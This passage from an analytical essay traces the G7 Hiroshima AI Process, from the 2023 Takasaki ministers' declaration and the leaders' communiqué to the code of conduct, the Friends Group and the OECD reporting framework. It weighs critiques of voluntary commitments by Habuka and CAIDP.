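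A place on the list also carries no official weight. NIST includes crosswalks from companies and other governments, and states that inclusion does not mean that NIST endorses the other framework or that either text fully covers the other.

#### Developing economies and the Friends Group's study

In the fifth point, the ministers sought to help developing and emerging economies adopt the OECD AI Principles and welcomed efforts to make AI rules interoperable around the world. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), made up of countries that support the process, includes projects on both in its action plan of 16 March 2026.

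Thailand held a workshop in August 2025 on an OECD toolkit for AI policy and planned a second with the OECD, Britain and Japan to test a prototype and collect views from Southeast Asia. This fits the fifth point well, because Britain and Japan, both G7 members, would be helping emerging economies use the OECD principles. Japan's development agency also taught an online course on AI for developing countries in 2025 and planned to expand it.

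In the group study on interoperability, volunteers compare the Hiroshima process with their own frameworks, or compare any two frameworks. Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea lead the study. Singapore and Japan plan to match the Hiroshima code of conduct to an expanded version of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' AI guide. The school is comparing the process's reporting framework with governance systems in education, and planned a working paper for 2026.

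Participation is voluntary. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), the initiatives run over the following year, so the study has until about March 2027. It is unclear whether any results are out yet. Japan is the only G7 government among those leading the work. The Friends Group traces its origins to the G7 leaders' instructions at Hiroshima and does not mention Annex 5, so the study continues work on the plan's subject but is not clearly a product of the plan.

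### Standards and the law

In his 2023 CSIS commentary, Habuka criticised the G7 texts for not addressing the link between standards and regulation. An international standard could give every auditor the same method for measuring the screening tool's errors, but the supplier would still not know what error rate the law allows, or whether meeting the standard would protect it if a rejected applicant sued. Habuka argued that companies will still face inconsistent demands unless standards fit each country's regulations and liability rules. He added that standards alone cannot settle questions of fairness and bias, which also require continuing discussion with the people affected.

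The criticism is sound. The workshop agenda in Annex 5 comes closest to the question, but it lists the benefits of regulation, standards and certification and does not address how one should affect another. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act creates a link between standards and regulation by presuming that a company following a harmonised European standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO standard alone does not have this effect.

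Habuka returned to interoperability in work with the legal scholar David Socol de la Osa. They looked for provisions matching the eleven items of the Hiroshima code of conduct in one document each from Canada, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, as of August 2024. Only four of the 55 cells in their table are blank. Canada's document has nothing on research priorities or on using AI for global challenges, Britain's also has nothing on global challenges, and the American one lacks an item on data quality, personal data and intellectual property. They conclude that there is "a high degree of interoperability" between the national frameworks and the code.

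That conclusion is too generous. Of the five documents, only the AI Act is binding, so the other four comparisons are mostly between voluntary texts. Japan's match is perfect because its ministries had put the Hiroshima principles into their guidelines. The American document is a list of voluntary commitments by AI companies, and a single commitment, on sharing information about safety risks, counts as a match for three items of the code. The table is useful for showing that governments are concerned with the same topics, but it doesn't measure how much each demands.

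The comparison also leaves Habuka's earlier criticism unanswered. Technical standards are only one of its eleven items, and it does not examine whether following a standard, or the code, would satisfy any country's law. It does suggest that governments could refer to the code in their legislation, for example through the codes of practice that the AI Act requires, and that even a voluntary code can influence private contracts and court rulings on liability. But it also acknowledges that the code is at present too vague to be of much practical use. It calls on the G7 to add common definitions, a framework for classifying risks and a system of certification, which the ministers had put on the agenda for their 2023 workshop.

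## From planned talks on generative AI to the Hiroshima AI Process

The ministers planned talks on generative AI in paragraph 47 of their Takasaki declaration. G7 leaders ordered the Hiroshima AI Process three weeks after the meeting, and paragraph 38 of their communiqué repeats most of the ministers' paragraph. The process produced the code of conduct that Habuka and Socol de la Osa found too vague.

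### The two paragraphs

The leaders kept nearly all of the ministers' content and made it firmer, as the communiqué text in Japan's Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023) shows.

| Point | Ministers, 30 April (paragraph 47) | Leaders, 20 May (paragraph 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking stock of generative AI | "in the near term" | "immediately" |
| Next step | "We plan to convene future G7 discussions" | "we task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process" |
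| Form | None given | A G7 working group |
| Date for the talks | None given | "by the end of this year" |
| Possible topics | Governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation, responsible use | The same five, with one reworded |
| OECD | To consider analysing the impact of policy developments | The same, and to cooperate in the process |
| GPAI | To run practical projects | The same, and to cooperate in the process |
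| Safety | To "continue promoting safety and trust" | Not in the passage on generative AI |

Both lists of topics begin with "could include", so neither text required discussion of any particular topic, such as copyright. The leaders reworded one topic, disinformation. The ministers had written of disinformation "including foreign information manipulation", while the leaders wrote of foreign information manipulation, including disinformation. Read strictly, the leaders' version excludes domestic disinformation, such as a fake video made by a domestic political campaign. The ministers did not keep to this narrower meaning in their later work.

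In the English version, "by the end of this year" could be the deadline for the discussions or for founding the process. In the Japanese version, which the Cabinet Office labels a provisional translation, the leaders tell ministers to found the process within the year. The Japan Times (2023) likewise reported that the G7 would start the initiative later in 2023. But according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the leaders' session on 19 May, ministers were to discuss generative AI promptly and report results within the year, and they followed this stricter timetable.

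### The three weeks between the texts

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, had taken up generative AI before the ministers met, receiving Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 10 April. Kishida's aide Seiji Kihara attended the meeting. Kihara (2023) wrote in the newsletter *せいじ便り 94号* that Kishida was the first G7 leader to receive Altman.

On 9 May, Kishida met six entrepreneurs and experts in their thirties and forties and announced a council on AI strategy, according to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). One of the six, from a body linked to the World Economic Forum, asked for international rules. *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* (Sim, 2023) describes what was apparently the same meeting, where the AI expert Takahiro Anno surprised Kishida by speaking in an imitation of his voice.

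Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process by name in an interview with Japanese media on 15 May, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *G7 "Need for AI Regulation... Discussing Hiroshima Process, Reporting Results This Year"*. He said the leaders would launch it by consensus. They discussed it on 19 May, at a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. They can hardly have designed the process during the lunch, so officials must have prepared it beforehand.

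### Who began the process

Most official accounts date the process to the summit. *Hiroshima AI Process*, the official website from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates the launch to May 2023, "following the Leaders' direction". Kihara credited the process to Japan as chair of the summit. In *安全、安心で信頼できるＡＩに向けて*, a speech at an OECD event, Kishida (2024) said he had launched the process himself.

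In its 2023 white paper, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, one of the three hosts in Takasaki, wrote that the ministers "agreed to establish a forum" on generative AI and that the summit communiqué was based on the results of their meeting. The ministry's December 2023 slides, *広島ＡＩプロセスについて*, also mention the forum. An agreement to establish a forum is firmer than the English declaration, in which the ministers only "plan to convene" discussions and set no date for them. Although the plan was real, the ministry had an interest in making its own meeting sound decisive.

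Both accounts are consistent with what Junji Suzuki, the communications minister by that autumn, told a forum in Kyoto. According to the machine-generated summary in Digital Watch's *Opening Session* (2023), he said that the ministers had discussed generative AI in Takasaki and that the leaders had decided to continue the discussion.

The shared wording seems to support Suzuki. Other sentences in paragraph 38 also come from the declaration with small changes, so someone evidently edited the ministers' text for the summit. For example, the ministers wanted "private sector-led" processes for technical standards, and the leaders deleted those words.

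But that doesn't prove that the ministers' plan caused the leaders' decision. Japan held the presidency for both meetings, and the same Japanese officials may have drafted both paragraphs, perhaps with a summit announcement already in mind. Kishida's meeting with Altman makes this plausible. However, ten days after that meeting, the Yomiuri reported on a draft of the declaration and mentioned no plan for talks, which is weak evidence against an announcement planned long in advance. Early drafts of the communiqué would be better evidence than the final texts.

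Even if Kishida's office had the idea first, the ministers made it easier to carry out. By 30 April every G7 member had accepted the five topics and the roles of the OECD and GPAI, so officials preparing the summit had little left to negotiate on those points. The leaders ordered the work and set the deadline, and its ambition probably came from Kishida.

### From the summit to the policy framework

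The Japanese government planned two more ministerial meetings by video, with a public consultation between them, according to the Cabinet Office's *広島AIプロセスの今後の進め方* (2023). The G7 largely kept to this plan.

The ministers first met on 7 September 2023, for one hour. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) records that they considered an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. They also agreed on an outline for a code of conduct for AI developers, which they saw as urgent, and promised principles for everyone involved with AI by the end of the year.

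On 9 October, the Japanese government presented the work at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, a United Nations event open to companies and civil society. According to Digital Watch's summary, the Japanese internet pioneer Jun Murai called for independent bodies to help monitor how organisations apply the principles and code.

The leaders published eleven guiding principles and the code of conduct on 30 October, two days before Britain's AI Safety Summit. In their statement (G7, 2023), they called on developers to commit to the code and told ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The code, titled *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, covers the same eleven subjects as the principles and offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems".

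The ministers adopted the framework on 1 December. It consists of the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code of conduct and cooperation on projects, according to *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministers extended the eleven principles, where applicable, to everyone who designs, supplies or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on responsible use. They also agreed on a work plan for the following years.

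The leaders endorsed the results on 6 December. In their statement, they repeated the clause from Takasaki that approaches and policy instruments may vary between members, so the basic compromise remained after seven months of work on a common code.

Some later histories mix up these dates. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, dates the leaders' agreement on the framework to 30 October in its background section, but correctly to December in a timeline further down.

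### What became of the five topics

Four of the five topics from Takasaki reached the code, and the fifth appears only in the twelfth principle.

| Topic in paragraph 47 | Code of conduct for developers | Elsewhere in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Adopt and disclose policies on AI governance and risk management (item 5) | The same principle for other users and suppliers, where applicable |
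| Intellectual property | Protect it, along with personal data, and control the data that goes into a system (item 11) | A shared risk in the OECD report |
| Transparency | Publish what a system can do, its limits, and its suitable and unsuitable uses (item 3) | A shared risk in the OECD report |
| Disinformation | Develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI-generated content (item 7) | Digital literacy (principle 12) and projects to test countermeasures |
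| Responsible use | No separate item | Principle 12 |

The topics became narrower between the Takasaki meeting and the Hiroshima code of conduct. In Takasaki, "governance" appeared in a section on how governments should steer AI, but in the code it means a company's internal policies. On copyright, the code calls for appropriate protection but leaves it to national law whether a developer may train a model on a book without permission. Watermarks address only part of the disinformation problem, because they can show voters that a video came from an AI system but not that a genuine photograph has a false caption.

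The code's other seven items go beyond the ministers' list. Developers should assess and reduce risks before and after release, share information about incidents, protect their systems against theft and intrusion, and invest in safety research. They should also support technical standards and prioritize problems such as climate change and health. Standards were prominent in the Takasaki declaration, but most of the detail on safety was new. Some of that detail probably came from the OECD report, which lists security and safety among the risks that G7 members shared. The ministers confirmed in December that the report had been an important input to the principles and the code.

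Roughly as paragraph 47 had proposed, the OECD supplied the analysis and GPAI planned projects on generative AI, including ways to authenticate content and trace its origin. GPAI, the OECD and UNESCO also backed a "global challenge" to test technology for countering AI-generated disinformation.

### The Friends Group and the reporting framework

The December 2023 work plan called for support from more countries and companies, and for a way to monitor how companies apply the code. Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, with 49 countries and regions, on 2 May 2024. *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists six more that joined by December: Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam.

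The Friends Group had 66 members by March 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), and 34 of them took part in that month's meeting in Tokyo. A parallel Partners' Community had 38 companies and other organisations. Members of the Friends Group support "the spirit" of the process, so the total is a better measure of goodwill than of change in national policy.

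Monitoring took longer to set up. A January 2026 study from Brookings, an American research institute, traces it to a March 2024 declaration in which G7 ministers, meeting in Trento, Italy, promised to develop monitoring mechanisms with the OECD's help. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations that summer and opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organisations answer questions based on the code's eleven actions, and the OECD publishes their answers.

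By May 2026, 25 organisations had each published a report, all dated 2025. The organisations included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Fayston Preparatory School.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications on them or use them. In its press release, the OECD stresses small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). The 2023 code was written for companies that make models. If the job-screening tool runs on another company's language model, the tool's supplier and an employer that uses it can now report too.

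More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. By the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list had grown to 60 reports, 35 of them from the new round. About 45 organisations submitted the 60 reports, as many reported twice. Ten of the new reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency and previously had none on the list. The list includes no organisations from China. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI pledged in May but had no reports from the new round on the list.

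The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, the day after the launch. In their declaration, they "commend" the revised reporting framework, describe it as a key platform for making approaches to AI risk more coherent, and welcome the Friends Group's action plan. They credit the process to Japan's 2023 presidency but don't mention Takasaki or refer to the code of conduct by name. They also planned new talks on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare, which was already an aim of the Takasaki action plan.

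### Voluntary commitments and rights

In a statement to G7 leaders in June 2025, CAIDP objected that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It asked for enforceable laws based on the principles of the Hiroshima process. It also wanted governments to ban AI technologies that violate human rights and to require the termination of systems that escape human control.

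The objection is strong, as the example of an applicant wrongly rejected by the screening tool shows. The model's developer may have reported that it tests for bias, and the applicant could read that report. But the code gives the applicant no right to an explanation, a second review or compensation, which would have to come from national law or a contract. The applicant also can't rely on the report being accurate, because the OECD does not verify submissions and warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. The system does not include the independent monitoring that Murai suggested.

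Supporters of the process point to its speed. In the Government of Japan's promotional article *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, said it mattered greatly that the G7 had completed a common framework in seven months, because the technology was advancing so fast. A binding text would have taken longer; the EU needed more than three years to turn the Commission's proposal into the AI Act. A treaty would also have forced Japan and the EU to settle their disagreement about regulation, whereas countries with very different laws could join the Friends Group without changing them.

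This is a good defence of starting with a voluntary code, but it doesn't answer the complaint about rights. CAIDP called the process "critical progress" in the same statement and later joined the Partners' Community. It asked governments to follow the code with law. In Paris a year later, the ministers called for wider participation in the reporting framework but proposed no enforceable rules based on the code.
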